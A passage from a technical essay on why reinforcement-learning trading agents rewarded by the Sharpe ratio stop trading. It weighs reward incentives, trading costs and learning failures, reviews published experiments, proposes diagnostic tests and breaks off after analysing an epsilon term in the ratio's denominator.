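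The pattern appears even when the market doesn't change. Cvitanić, Lazrak and Wang (2007), in *Implications of Sharpe Ratio as a Performance Measure in Multi-Period Settings*, imagine a stock that has a 60% chance each quarter of rising 10% and otherwise falls 10%, while cash earns nothing. Their manager targets an average return of 2% a quarter over a year and wants the highest Sharpe ratio for final wealth. This ratio is calculated across the possible outcomes for the year, whereas the earlier example used the daily returns in a single record.

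The manager starts with 109% of the fund in the stock, using some borrowed money. The best plan cuts this to 79% after a good quarter and raises it to 148% after a bad one. After three good quarters the position is 44%, and after three bad ones it is 314%. The odds never change, so the difference comes only from the manager's past results. An investor with a standard utility function that values proportional gains and losses the same at every level of wealth would keep the share constant.

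If the manager's performance period ends after six months and a new one begins, the position returns to 103% whatever happened in the first half. Episode length therefore matters for a trading agent too. A one-year episode gives an agent with early gains a reason to stay cautious for months, and a shorter episode resets the record sooner. But shorter periods also reduce the one-year Sharpe ratio, which in the same example is 0.403 for two six-month plans and 0.421 for the plan that covers the full year.

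Human fund managers may behave like this. Cvitanić and colleagues simulated 3,000 years of returns and found shifts in risk similar to those Brown and colleagues reported for mutual funds in 1996. In the 1996 study, funds that did poorly in the first half of the year tended to take more risk in the second. Later researchers questioned that evidence, one because of how the study estimated volatility and another because the result did not hold in different data. Competition for new investors could also produce the same behaviour, even if managers were not trying to maximise a Sharpe ratio.

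### Whether trained agents can use their record

An agent can cut its exposure after early gains only if it can detect them. Sood and colleagues' agent does not observe *A* or *B*, which reflect about a year of its own results. It may be able to infer from recent prices whether it has made gains, but it can't distinguish two histories that match over the 60 days it observes.

The agent in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Factor Investment* (Liu and Yang, 2025) also lacks this information. It observes a small set of factors that summarise stock returns, and the differential Sharpe ratio is one of three rewards that Liu and Yang test. For both agents, the same action in the same observed situation can earn different rewards, depending on past results the agent can't see. This makes a rule such as "stop when ahead" harder to learn and adds noise to everything else the agent learns.

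The reported results show little sign that these agents retreat into cash. Sood and colleagues' agents could hold cash, yet their annual volatility averaged 12.5% over ten test years, compared with 14.6% for a conventional portfolio optimiser. An account that held mostly cash would have been far less volatile. Liu and Yang's agent always has to hold positions, because its long positions must add up to 100% of capital and its short positions to another 100%.

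Sinha (2024), in *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning for Portfolio Allocation*, tried the reward that Sood and colleagues had used and got an agent that put its money into a single stock. Several other rewards in the thesis had a similar effect, so the differential ratio may not have been the cause. Sinha warns that training on this reward does not necessarily produce a better Sharpe ratio, and criticises Sood and colleagues for not reporting their agents' portfolio weights. Without those weights, readers cannot check whether the agents invested less after a good run. A direct test would be to give identical agents different starting values of *A* and *B*, let them observe both values, and compare how much they then invest. Published tests of this kind appear to be rare.

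## Second explanation: not trading is the right decision

Suppose an agent's forecasts earn an average of 5 basis points (hundredths of one per cent) per trade before costs, or $5 on a $10,000 trade. Buying and later selling costs 10 basis points, or $10, which leaves an average loss of $5. Reversing every trade would increase the average loss to $15. If the code gives a flat account a score of zero, no trading policy has a higher expected score, and an agent that stays in cash has made the right decision.

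An agent rewarded by profit should also decide not to trade. The Sharpe ratio doesn't cause the inaction in this case, and a different reward would make the agent trade only if it encouraged losing trades.

### How good a forecast has to be

Suppose a price rises or falls by 1% each day with equal probability, and an agent makes one-day trades at a round-trip cost of 0.1%. If the agent guesses the direction correctly with probability *p*, its edge is (2*p* − 1) × 1%. It has to be right 52.5% of the time to have the 5-basis-point edge in the example, and 55% of the time to break even. Shorter trades are harder because the price has less time to move while the cost stays the same. If the price typically moves 0.2% in an hour, an agent making one-hour trades has to be right 75% of the time to break even.

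A weak forecast can be profitable if the agent holds its position for long enough. If the position gains 5 basis points a day and trading costs 10, the agent breaks even after two days and is 15 basis points ahead after five. The opening arithmetic therefore justifies not trading only if the edge disappears before the agent can recover the cost. The agent needs no forecast to buy an asset like the one in the earlier examples, whose average excess return of 0.03% a day covers a 0.1% cost in less than four days.

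For large investors, most of the cost of trading is market impact, which depends on their share of a stock's trading volume. *Trading Volume Alpha* (Goyenko, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) uses neural networks to predict each stock's volume and chooses trades accordingly. When predicted volume is low, the best trade shrinks, perhaps to zero. Impact rises steeply as volume falls, so overestimating volume and trading too much costs more than underestimating it and trading too little, which makes the best policy cautious. In the paper's simulations, a daily strategy that was extremely profitable before costs was much less profitable after them.

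Goyenko and colleagues also find that better volume forecasts can improve a portfolio's after-cost performance as much as better return forecasts can, so knowing when not to trade is valuable. Their investor weighs average return against variance instead of maximising a Sharpe ratio, so the work describes a sensible response to trading costs but doesn't show what a Sharpe-rewarded agent learns.

### Invested but not rebalancing

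Trading costs can also justify holding a substantial position and leaving it alone. In standard portfolio theory, an investor who can trade for free keeps a constant share of wealth in a risky asset. Every price change moves the share away from its target, so the investor has to trade continually. When trading has a cost proportional to the amount traded, it is better to let the share drift within a band, called the no-trade region. *Multiperiod Portfolio Optimization* (2016) gives the rule that an investor inside the region does not trade, and an investor outside it trades only as far as the boundary.

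*Capital Market Equilibrium with Transaction Costs* (Constantinides, 1986, reprinted 2005) found that investors respond to large transaction costs by trading far less often and in smaller amounts. This does them little harm, because small departures from the ideal portfolio barely reduce their wellbeing. *Portfolio Selection with Transaction Costs* (Davis and Norman, 1990) solves the problem for an investor who also spends from the account. That investor buys or sells only when their holdings of cash and stock reach the edge of a wedge-shaped region.

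Guasoni and Muhle-Karbe (2012), in *Portfolio Choice with Transaction Costs*, give a formula for the band. Let *v* be the share the investor would hold if trading were free, *ε* the gap between buying and selling prices as a fraction of the price, and *γ* the investor's aversion to risk. For small costs, the edges are approximately

*v* ± (3/(4*γ*) × *v*² × (1 − *v*)²)^(1/3) × *ε*^(1/3)

The ideal share *v* is the asset's mean excess return divided by the product of *γ* and its variance. The example asset has a mean excess return of 0.03% a day and a volatility of 1%, so the ideal share for an investor with a *γ* of 6 is 50%. The table shows the band around that target and how far the price would have to rise before an investor who starts at 50% sells anything.

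| Round-trip cost | No-trade region | Price rise before first sale |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 49.1% to 50.9% | 4% |
| 0.1% | 48.0% to 52.0% | 8% |
| 1% | 45.7% to 54.3% | 19% |

The band's width depends on the cube root of the cost, so a cost ten times larger makes the band only about twice as wide, and even a tiny cost produces a noticeable band. At a cost of 0.1%, the investor would wait about three months on average before the first adjustment. The costs and the drift together are equivalent to losing only about 0.003% of the account a year.

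*The dual optimizer for the growth-optimal portfolio under transaction costs* (2010) provides a check on the approximation. For a less cautious investor, with a *γ* of 1 and the same 50% target, its formula gives a total width of 7.2 percentage points at a transaction cost of 0.1%. The next term in the formula changes this width by only 0.01 points.

An investor whose ideal share of wealth in an asset is 100% buys at the start and never trades again, because price changes can't move that share. The agents that Théate and Ernst trained on index funds behaved much like this. Owning several assets may also reduce trading. Guasoni and Muhle-Karbe cite a heuristic calculation in which adding a second, unrelated asset widens the no-trade band for the first.

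All of these investors hold a position, and the one in the table always has about half the account at risk. *Portfolio Optimization under Transaction Costs with Recursive Preferences* (2024) finds that costs shift the centre of the band towards smaller positions, but when costs are small, the shift is much smaller than the band's width. In these models, an asset with a positive expected excess return still belongs in the portfolio when costs are small, so the no-trade region can't justify an agent that leaves the asset out altogether.

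The theory also fits a Sharpe-rewarded agent only loosely, because the band surrounds a preferred position size and the Sharpe ratio does not favour any particular size. It does favour particular proportions among several risky assets, so an agent that holds a portfolio may have good reason to let those proportions drift somewhat.

When an agent trades on forecasts, its target position moves with them. Guasoni and Muhle-Karbe expect the no-trade band to be wider when a forecast is extreme, because the target will probably move back on its own. No one had solved this model when they wrote, but they suggest that trading costs could remove almost all the benefit of timing the market, even when the predictability of returns is statistically significant.

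### Do trained agents have an edge?

In *AI-Driven Portfolio Management*, a master's thesis at the University of Turku, Aarnio (2025) tested whether learning agents could beat the simple strategy of keeping a tenth of the money in each of ten large US stocks. The agents, trained with three common algorithms (PPO, A2C and DDPG), divided their money among the same stocks and couldn't hold cash or sell short. They learned from daily data for 2010–2019 and then traded through 2020–2024 without further training, paying 0.1% of the amount traded.

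| Strategy | Annual growth | Sharpe ratio | Largest fall from a peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weighting | 20.9% | 1.075 | 30.7% |
| DDPG | 19.6% | 0.916 | 32.5% |
| A2C | 17.6% | 0.840 | 33.4% |
| PPO | 17.1% | 0.805 | 31.9% |

None of the agents' Sharpe ratios differed significantly from the benchmark's (p-values of about 0.46 to 0.51). The agents shifted heavily between stocks, and their total trading costs were 15 to 34 times those of equal weighting. Shorter training runs from several random starting points led to the same conclusion.

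The reward in the thesis is the log return minus trading costs, although the thesis describes it as risk-adjusted. The experiment therefore tests whether agents rewarded for profit found an edge, and provides no evidence about Sharpe rewards. It also can't rule out a small edge, because Aarnio acknowledges that a few years of data is not enough for a model to show decisive superiority.

The results also don't support holding cash. Equal weighting earned a Sharpe ratio above 1, so an agent with no forecasting ability should have bought all ten stocks and mostly left them alone. Part of that return may come from hindsight in choosing the stocks, which included Nvidia and Apple. But in any market where simply holding the assets is profitable, an agent without an edge should stay invested and trade little.

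The case for holding cash is stronger in currency trading, because there is no general reason to expect euros to gain against the dollar. Mertens (2025), in *The use of Reinforcement Learning in Algorithmic Trading*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, trained agents on hourly euro–dollar prices. The agents could choose any exposure from fully short to fully long, including none, and paid both a percentage fee and the spread. Their reward was the change in the account's value, so this too is evidence about profit. Mertens varied the size and shape of the networks, how they processed prices and several other features. No version made consistent profits on data it hadn't trained on.

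If those agents had no edge, they should have held cash. But an agent's failure to profit doesn't prove that no profitable strategy exists. Mertens suggests that other parts of the experiment may have limited performance, since changing the network's shape made no significant difference on new data.

Some agents appear to have had an edge after costs, including Moody and Saffell's early system and Borrageiro and colleagues' Bitcoin agent, but researchers may be more likely to publish successes than failures. On this evidence, it is reasonable to suspect but not assume that an idle agent has no edge, especially if it was designed to trade often in a liquid market.

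### When every available trade loses money

An agent may be unable to stay out of a losing market because its designer forbade holding cash or allowed only long and short positions. If every choice then has a negative expected excess return, the more volatile of two choices with the same expected return has the higher Sharpe ratio.

Suppose an agent must choose between two assets that each lose 0.02% a day relative to cash, after costs. The first has a daily volatility of 1% and a Sharpe ratio of −0.02. The second has a volatility of 2% and a ratio of −0.01. The agent scores better with the second asset, although it is riskier and loses just as much on average. An asset that loses 0.03% a day at 2% volatility has a ratio of −0.015, so the agent would score better even with that one than with the less volatile asset, which loses less.

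A larger position in the less volatile asset wouldn't raise the ratio, since position size doesn't affect it. The agent has to add volatility without lowering its expected return much, perhaps by moving all its money from several stocks into one. A designer who had just forbidden cash to get the agent to trade could mistake the resulting risk-taking for success.

CFA Institute's *Refining the Sharpe Ratio* (2010) says negative ratios can be counterintuitive and summarises a proposed modification. Israelsen's *A refinement to the Sharpe ratio and information ratio* (2005) changes the denominator to correct the rankings when excess returns are negative. But Akeda's *Another Interpretation of Negative Sharpe Ratio* argues that the intuition is wrong and the ratio can rank investments whatever its sign.

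One defence of the ordinary ratio is that investors can combine a risky asset with cash. Someone who puts half their money in the riskier asset and half in cash has a volatility of 1% and loses 0.01% a day. Putting everything in the calmer asset gives the same volatility but loses twice as much. The ranking is therefore sensible for an investor who can hold cash, though holding only cash would be better still. The defence doesn't apply to an agent that isn't allowed to hold cash.

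An agent that can hold cash may still have trouble learning that it should. Under the exact ratio, shrinking a position in the calmer asset leaves the score at −0.02 until the position reaches zero. An agent that adjusts its position gradually therefore gets no reward for moving toward cash, while moving into a more volatile asset improves its score immediately.

### Inaction that costs can't justify

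This explanation fails wherever a profitable policy exists. An experimenter can guarantee one by building a known edge into artificial prices. With real prices, one nearly always exists in training, because the agent sees the same history many times and could memorise it. If a price rises by 1% on half of the year's 252 trading days, an agent that remembers those days and buys only for them makes about 113% before compounding, after a 0.1% cost on each round trip.

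Holding cash can therefore be the best decision for the future even when another policy would earn more reward in training. An agent that settles on holding cash in its training data has usually missed a policy with a higher score, perhaps because the network was small, the training run was short or the rewards were noisy. Missing it may be fortunate, since memorised trades rarely work on new prices. Mertens found a similar trade-off between how much a network could learn and how well it performed on unseen data. The lack of a real edge can justify the agent's decision, but it doesn't fully explain how the agent came to make it.

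Proportional costs also can't explain why an agent shrinks its positions when trading is still profitable, because they lower the Sharpe ratio equally at every position size. An investor might choose a tiny position out of extreme caution, but if an agent rewarded by the Sharpe ratio settles on one, the cause is something else, such as market impact, a failure to learn, or the fact that the ratio doesn't change with position size.

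## Third explanation: the agent failed to learn, and how to tell the causes apart

An agent can end up in cash even when its reward favours trading and a profitable policy exists. Reinforcement learning improves a policy in small steps, starting from almost random behaviour. Random trading loses money to costs, so the easiest improvement is often to trade less. An agent that keeps trading less ends up holding only cash.

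### How an agent gets stuck in cash

The asset in the earlier examples has a mean excess return of 0.03% a day and a volatility of 1%. Suppose each purchase and each sale costs 0.05% of the amount traded. An agent that buys once and holds makes about 7.6% a year, minus the cost of one purchase.

An untrained agent might in effect toss a coin each day to decide whether to be fully invested or flat, so it changes its position every second day on average. It earns 0.015% a day from the asset and pays 0.025% a day in costs, so it loses about 2.5% a year. An agent that picks at random among long, flat and short loses about 11% a year, because switching between long and short costs twice as much as moving between either one and flat.

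Now let the agent be invested each day with probability *p*, regardless of what it held the day before. It changes its position on a fraction 2*p*(1 − *p*) of days, so its average daily profit, in per cent, is

0.03*p* − 0.1*p*(1 − *p*)

| Chance of being invested each day | Average profit per year |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 10% | −1.5% |
| 20% | −2.5% |
| 35% | −3.1% |
| 50% | −2.5% |
| 70% | 0% |
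| 90% | 4.5% |
| 100% | 7.6% |

Small improvements lead an agent that starts at 50% to invest more often until it is fully invested, but they lead one that starts at 20% to invest less often until it holds only cash. The dividing line is a starting point of 35%. Holding only cash is a local optimum here, meaning any small change makes the result worse even though a large change would make it better.

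The trap exists whenever a round trip costs more than the asset is expected to gain in a day. It doesn't depend on the Sharpe ratio. A Sharpe reward produces the same trap if the code gives a flat agent a score of zero, but the dividing line is then at about 23%, so slightly fewer starting points in this example lead to cash.

An agent that observes its own position can learn separate rules for when it is flat and when it is invested. While it still behaves randomly, buying earns 0.03% that day but costs 0.05%, so staying flat looks better. Once it owns the asset, holding is better than selling by 0.08%. Buying becomes profitable once the agent has learned to hold for at least four days. If it stops buying before it learns to hold, it gets no more practice at holding.

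### Noise, exploration and a constant reward

Noisy returns make the trap harder to escape. Suppose an agent invests for a trial period, compares its average return with the zero return on cash, then sticks with whichever option did better. Even without costs, it wrongly chooses cash 45% of the time after a trial of 20 days, 32% after a year and 7% after ten years.

An agent with an unlucky start moves to cash, where every reward is zero, and learns nothing more about the asset. The opposite mistake corrects itself, because an agent with a lucky start keeps investing and collecting evidence. The simulator could calculate what any other position would have earned, but standard algorithms learn only from the actions the agent took.

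Exploration, in which the agent tries actions at random to avoid this problem, works poorly when a trade takes time to become profitable. An agent that is nearly always flat and occasionally invests for a single day gains 0.03% on average and pays 0.1% for the round trip. It loses 0.07% on average and learns not to trade, although holding for four days would have been profitable. Even an agent that decides by coin toss each day whether to be invested stays invested for ten days in a row only once in 1,024 attempts. Most algorithms also explore less as training goes on, so an agent that settles on cash early has fewer chances to learn to trade.

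A reward that stays constant while the agent does nothing can have a similar effect. *TradeR* (Suri, Shi and colleagues, 2021) trained a system to trade 35 S&P 500 stocks at one-minute intervals and compared three rewards: the cash left in the account, the profit since the start of the episode, and the gain or loss at each step. The second reward did not change when the agent chose "hold". Agents trained on it often made an early profit and then did nothing for the rest of the episode.

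Suri and colleagues regard this as a failure to find the best policy. The algebra supports them, because although adding up profit-to-date at every step counts early gains many times, any later gain still raises the total. A perfect optimiser would therefore have kept trading while profitable trades remained. Rewarding each step's gain or loss avoided the constant reward, but that reward was so noisy that the agent learned poorly. Of the three rewards, none of which contains a Sharpe ratio, the cash balance worked best.

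### A correct reward and a known solution

An agent's failure to learn is hard to prove when nobody knows the best policy. Wong and Campajola (2026), in *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough*, avoided this problem by using a trading model that other researchers had already solved.

In the model, a broker takes orders from clients and offsets them by trading in the open market. One client has private information about where the price is heading, and the others trade for unrelated reasons. Fast trading is expensive, but slow trading leaves the broker holding inventory that can lose value. A formula gives the broker's best trading rate in every situation.

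Wong and Campajola replaced the broker with an agent trained by PPO, an algorithm that uses an actor network to choose actions and a critic network to estimate future reward. They derived the reward from the broker's payoff and checked numerically that the code matched it. They then trained each version five times, for four million steps each time.

When only the informed client traded, an ordinary feedforward network came fairly close to the formula, with a typical error of 5.5 on trading rates that range from −100 to 100. When the other clients also placed random orders, the error was 20.4, and the agent's average payoff was −7.06, compared with 0.13 for the best policy. A recurrent network, which keeps a memory of earlier steps, did worse, with an error of 31.3 and a payoff of −39.2.

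The feedforward network could probably represent the right policy. When Wong and Campajola trained it directly on the correct actions, its error fell to 2.3, and it stayed accurate when it controlled the simulator. They didn't run this check with the random orders, but those orders add only one term to the formula.

The critic is a more likely cause. It was good at predicting whether the broker's overall situation was favourable, but poor at predicting which action would help. Wong and Campajola compared two trading rates, 20 units apart, in 120 situations. The critic rated the better one higher 51.7% of the time, about the same as chance. Such a critic gives the actor little guidance on whether to trade more or less.

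Multiplying every reward by 100 leaves the best policy unchanged, but it reduced the average payoff from −5.8 to −35.0 and made all five training runs worse. This matters for any comparison between profit and the Sharpe ratio as rewards, because dividing by volatility also changes the size of the rewards.

The experiment shows that agents failed to learn, not that they stopped trading. Wong and Campajola don't report that any agent stopped trading or give the payoff of a broker that never trades. A rough calculation from the model's parameters puts that payoff at about −40, nearly all of it from the penalty for inventory left over at the end. The feedforward agent scored far better than that, so its trading helped. The recurrent agent scored about the same as a broker that never trades, but we can't tell from the score alone whether it traded too little or traded badly.

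### Idle market makers

Two experiments with market makers produced inactive agents even though neither used a Sharpe reward. A market maker offers to buy at one price and sell at a slightly higher one, and tries to earn the difference.

In *JaxMARL-HFT*, Mohl, Frey and colleagues (2025) trained a market maker on a year of Amazon share data containing about 400 million orders. A second agent, which had to buy or sell a set number of shares, learned in the same market. At each step the market maker chose among eight options, including not trading. Its reward was the profit on each trade, measured against the midpoint price. Some versions of the reward also counted gains and losses on its inventory or penalised it for holding any.

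The market maker learned to trade very rarely. It used only two of its options besides staying out, and the inventory penalty made it stay out even more. Mohl and colleagues say that never trading seems to be optimal under this family of rewards, because the rewards are not divided by the volume traded. Dividing by volume would leave the reward undefined for a market maker that never traded, since it would be zero divided by zero.

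Inaction may well have been the right decision in this simulator. None of the trained market makers made a net profit, and they lost about 0.2 ticks on average (a tick is the smallest amount the price can move). Agents that had to quote prices at every step did markedly worse. The simulator also cancelled unfilled orders at each step, so the agent lost its place in the queue. Mohl and colleagues suspect that this made profits harder to earn.

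These results don't rule out a profitable policy that training missed. The agent hadn't fully learned to be inactive either, since it lost money and would have lost nothing by never trading. It still outperformed a standard market-making formula, so a nearly idle agent can win a comparison by losing less than an active one.

*Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning Market Making* (Nand and Guney, 2026) provides stronger evidence for a learning failure. Nand and Guney trained two market makers on simulated prices, each for 400 episodes of up to 200 steps. One learned only from profit, while the other also faced penalties for holding too much stock or too little cash.

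The profit-only agent had long stretches of zero reward, which Nand and Guney interpret as a sign that it was avoiding trades. They suggest it set its buying and selling prices so that few people would accept them. The agent with penalties generally kept its two prices closer together and earned much more in total.

The idle agent made less profit than the other agent in the same kind of market, so it had apparently missed a policy that would have earned it more reward. But Nand and Guney report no trade counts or repeated runs with different random seeds, so the difference could be partly luck. Their inventory penalty also seems to have increased trading, whereas the one Mohl and colleagues used reduced it, so neither result supports a general rule about how such penalties affect activity.

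### A Sharpe reward that led to more trading

*Intra-Day Electricity Trading with Reinforcement Learning* (Kittler, 2020), a master's thesis at Linköping University, directly compares a Sharpe reward with profit. The agents traded German electricity for delivery at a particular hour, and at each step they could own zero, one or two megawatt-hours (MWh). Kittler trained one agent on each of four rewards, using the same algorithm and settings, and tested them on 3,481 contracts. The Sharpe reward was the Sharpe ratio over the latest five steps.

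| Reward | Mean profit per MWh traded | Median profit per MWh traded |
|---|---|---|
| Average selling price minus average buying price | €10.09 | €2.83 |
| Change in account value | €6.94 | €1.91 |
| Sharpe ratio | €1.77 | €0.34 |
| Logarithmic change in account value | €0.51 | €0.05 |

The Sharpe-rewarded agent made more trades than the two agents rewarded by profit, but earned much less from each MWh. The profit-rewarded agents learned to sell during brief spikes in the electricity price and buy again afterwards. The Sharpe-rewarded agent had little incentive to do this, because a large gain raises the standard deviation as well as the mean.

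All four agents increased their own rewards during training, and Kittler concludes that they differed because of their incentives, not because some had learned less well. The Sharpe ratio therefore changed what the agent learned but did not make it inactive.

The comparison used only one agent per reward, and the thesis describes no trading fee. Without trading costs, an agent has no reason to switch from random trading to holding cash. The result is still a counterexample to the claim that a Sharpe reward always discourages trading, but an agent that pays to trade might behave differently.

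The same caution applies to language models that trade, which could fall into the trap if reinforcement learning trained them to choose among "buy", "sell" and "hold". *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 185 studies of such systems and related tools. Of the 80 that tested a complete trading system, 47 reported explicit transaction costs. When a study leaves out costs, an agent that keeps trading is weak evidence that its training method avoids the trap.

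### What each explanation predicts

Inactivity alone isn't enough to identify its cause. This applies to both the AAVE agent and the early policies that drifted into cash while Pishehvar was developing a tax-aware portfolio model. Four tests can help separate the explanations. They follow from the explanations and are not an established protocol.

| Test | The ratio favours inaction | Inaction is correct | The agent failed to learn |
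|---|---|---|---|
| Score fixed policies with the training reward | Flat, tiny or rare trading scores at least as well as the intended trading | No realistic trading policy beats flat on reward or profit | A good trading policy clearly beats flat |
| Plant an edge larger than costs | The agent stays flat, takes tiny positions or trades rarely | The agent starts trading | The agent stays flat, at least in some runs |
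| Raise costs from zero | The agent is already inactive at zero cost | Trading stops near the break-even cost | Trading stops well below the break-even cost, or at different costs in different runs |
| Start from a good policy | Positions shrink while the reward holds steady or rises | A truly profitable policy survives, and an unprofitable one shrinks while profit improves | The policy survives, or gets worse while the reward falls |

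More than one cause can be present. An agent may have both a faulty reward and no edge in its market, so a single test is rarely enough.

### Scoring fixed policies

The quickest test requires no training. The designer runs several fixed policies through the same code that trains the agent, with the same costs, interest and starting averages. These should include one that holds no position, one that trades at random, one known to be good, and ideally a copy of the good one with every position cut to 1% of its size. The designer should add up and discount the rewards exactly as the algorithm does, because the agent maximises that total rather than the Sharpe ratio in the final report.

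The next table applies the test to the example asset, with trading costs of 0.05% each way for the coin-toss policy. The right-hand column shows the results if cash pays 4% a year and the code fails to subtract it.

| Policy | Annual ratio, interest subtracted | Annual ratio, interest counted |
|---|---|---|
| Fully invested | 0.48 | 0.73 |
| 1% invested | 0.48 | 25.7 |
| Coin toss | −0.22 | 0.13 |
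| Flat | Undefined, often set to 0 | Undefined, or very large |

If the code subtracts interest and sets the flat score to zero, an agent that ends up flat has missed a better policy. If the code counts interest as part of the return, an agent with tiny positions has done what the reward encourages. An agent that settles on a tiny position when interest is subtracted may also have learned correctly, since it scores the same as a fully invested one.

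Random trading is useful in this test because it resembles the agent's early behaviour. If staying flat beats random trading and a good policy beats staying flat, the agent may face the kind of trap described above. The scores need to cover many episodes because a Sharpe ratio measured over a single year is very imprecise.

Kittler did something close to this later in the thesis, by plotting the rewards that simple strategies would have received in a few example episodes. One strategy traded at random, and another sold whenever the price jumped by at least 25%, a rule Kittler wrote after watching a trained agent. The rule's median profit was €4.60 per MWh, compared with €4.02 for the agent and zero for random trading.

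Finding a good policy for real prices is harder, because one that has only memorised the training data doesn't count. The designer needs either artificial data with a known edge or a simple rule that makes money on new data after costs.

### Planting an edge

Suppose the agent can observe a signal that alternates between 20 days on and 20 days off. The asset gains 0.2% a day on average while the signal is on and nothing on average while it is off. Its daily volatility is 1% throughout. If a round trip costs 0.1%, an agent that follows the signal makes about 25% a year, with a Sharpe ratio of about 2.2.

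If an agent trades this asset but holds cash on real prices, the real prices may not offer enough of an edge, or the edge may be too weak or complicated for the agent to learn. The designer can check by shrinking the planted edge until the agent stops trading. In this example, following the signal breaks even at a gain of 0.005% a day. If the agent already stops trading at 0.05%, its inactivity on real data is poor evidence that no profitable trade exists.

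An agent that stays flat despite a large planted edge has either a bad incentive or a learning problem. Retraining it on profit, with everything else unchanged, helps tell them apart. The designer should first rescale the profit reward to about the size of the Sharpe reward, because the broker experiment shows how much scale alone can matter. If the agent then starts trading, the Sharpe reward or the code that computes it was probably responsible. If the agent stays flat under both rewards, the cause is more likely to be the algorithm, the network or the information the agent receives.

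With artificial prices, the correct answer is known, but it can still be hard to learn. PPO failed to find the solution to the broker model, which was also artificial.

### Raising costs from zero

The designer can also train new agents at a range of trading costs, starting from zero. If inaction is correct at the original cost, the agents should stop trading near a break-even cost that the designer can calculate. For example, an agent with an edge of 5 basis points per trade should stop when a round trip costs about 5 basis points.

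A learning failure can stop trading much sooner. In the coin-toss example, the dividing line between investing and cash depends on the round-trip cost:

| Round-trip cost | Agent ends up in cash if it starts below |
|---|---|
| 0.03% or less | Never |
| 0.05% | 20% |
| 0.1% | 35% |
| 0.2% | 42.5% |

An agent that begins by investing on one day in three would go flat at any cost above 0.09%, even though buying once and holding for a year would still be profitable at 50 times that cost.

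Raising the trading cost gradually while a single agent trains gives a sharper comparison. An agent that has learned to hold the asset at zero cost should keep holding it as the cost rises, as long as holding it remains worthwhile. If it keeps trading at a cost where newly trained agents hold no position, the new agents failed to find a policy that was available to them.

If an agent still holds no position when trading costs are set to zero, something else must explain it, such as the reward, noisy returns or an asset with no edge. For this test, the designer must also switch off fixed fees and market impact, since market impact alone can make a Sharpe-rewarded agent prefer small positions.

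Each cost level needs several training runs. If every run ends up flat, the incentive or the market is a plausible cause. If only some do, chance during training probably matters. Training may also have mattered in the AAVE experiment, where the agent trained with REINFORCE went flat while the one trained with DQN traded under the same reward. Unless the two policies scored equally well, at least one algorithm missed the best policy.

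### Starting from a good policy

In the last test, the designer trains a network to copy a good policy and then continues training it with reinforcement learning. If the agent keeps that policy and scores well, but agents trained from scratch stop trading, the problem is finding the policy. In the coin-toss example, an agent that starts fully invested would have to fall below 35% invested before small improvements led it to cash.

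If the agent drifts towards cash, its reward and profit show why. A rising reward with falling profit suggests that the ratio favours smaller or rarer trades. If both rise, the original policy was probably losing money after costs. If the reward falls, training is making the policy worse.

The closest published experiment is again by Wong and Campajola. They kept the broker's formula fixed and trained PPO to add a correction to it, which started at zero. When trading costs matched the formula, the average payoff moved from 0.0688 to 0.0690, well within the margin of error. When they halved the costs, so the formula was no longer ideal, the correction improved the payoff in all five runs but closed only 2.2% of the gap to the new best policy. PPO could therefore stay near a good policy that it had not been able to find from scratch, but improved on it only slowly.

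Their method made drift into cash unlikely, however. PPO couldn't alter the formula itself, and the correction began to change only after the critic had trained alone for 100 updates. They also saved each agent at five points during training and kept the version that did best on separate data, which would hide any later decline. Wider exploration lowered the payoff in all five runs. A test for drift into cash should let the whole policy change and report its average exposure throughout training as well as at the end.

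## Adding a constant or a floor to the volatility

A designer whose agent has stopped trading may keep the Sharpe ratio as the reward and change only its denominator, believing that the ratio ranks strategies sensibly at ordinary levels of volatility and fails only as volatility approaches zero. The usual fix is to add a small constant, called epsilon, to the denominator. A volatility floor similarly replaces any measured volatility below a set minimum with that minimum.

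Many programs already include an epsilon, mainly to avoid dividing by zero. fynance's *SharpeLoss*, used to train neural networks on the Sharpe ratio, adds 0.00000001 (1e-8) to the standard deviation. Gymnasium's *Reward Wrappers* describes a general tool for rescaling an agent's rewards, with the same default epsilon. A constant this small barely changes the score of an ordinary strategy, but it also does almost nothing to discourage tiny positions.

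### How large epsilon has to be

With epsilon *e*, an agent that keeps a constant share *w* of its capital in the risky asset scores

*wm* / (*ws* + *e*) = (*m* / *s*) × *ws* / (*ws* + *e*)

The first factor is the ordinary Sharpe ratio. The second is the fraction of it that the agent receives, which rises from 0 towards 1 as the position grows. The table gives that fraction for the example asset, whose daily volatility is 1% (0.01). Like the other calculations in this section, these are worked examples, not results from trained agents.

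| Share invested | *e* = 1e-8 | *e* = 0.0001 | *e* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% | 50% | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| 1% | 99.99% | 50% | 1% |
| 100% | 100% | 99% | 50% |
| 500% | 100% | 99.8% | 83% |

An agent receives half the full score when *w* equals *e*/*s*. With an epsilon of 1e-8, that is one millionth of its capital, or $1 in a $1 million account. Going from 1% invested to fully invested would raise its annual ratio by only about 0.00005. The sampling error in a measured ratio is far larger, so the agent can't realistically detect the improvement.

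An epsilon of 0.01 gives the agent a reason to invest more. While *ws* is much smaller than *e*, the denominator hardly changes, so the reward is close to profit divided by a constant. But the incentive continues past full investment. An agent that invests all its capital without borrowing receives 50% of the maximum reward, while one that borrows to hold five times its capital receives 83%. Under the exact ratio, borrowing would not increase the reward.

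A large epsilon can also change which asset the agent prefers. Consider a second asset with a mean excess return of 0.05% a day and a volatility of 2%, which give it an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.40, below the first asset's 0.48. With any epsilon above 0.005, a fully invested agent scores better with the second asset, because the constant makes up a larger part of the first asset's denominator. This weakens the control over risk that a designer may have chosen the Sharpe ratio to provide.

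An intermediate value such as 0.001 is a possible compromise. It gives the agent half the full score at 10% invested and 91% when fully invested, so it has a clear reason to take more than a tiny position and much less reason to borrow. The right value depends on the asset's volatility and on how often the code measures returns. A constant that suits daily stock returns would be far too large for returns measured every minute.

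Epsilon matters more when trading has a market impact. In the earlier example, impact costs a fully invested agent 0.02% of the account a day, and the exact ratio favours the smallest possible position. Adding epsilon gives the agent a definite best size:

| Epsilon | Best share to invest |
|---|---|
| 1e-8 | 0.12% |
| 0.0001 | 11% |
| 0.001 | 30% |
| 0.01 | 58% |

The default value prevents division by zero, but the agent rewarded by the Sharpe ratio still invests almost nothing. An agent rewarded only by profit would invest 75%.

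### When the agent expects to lose

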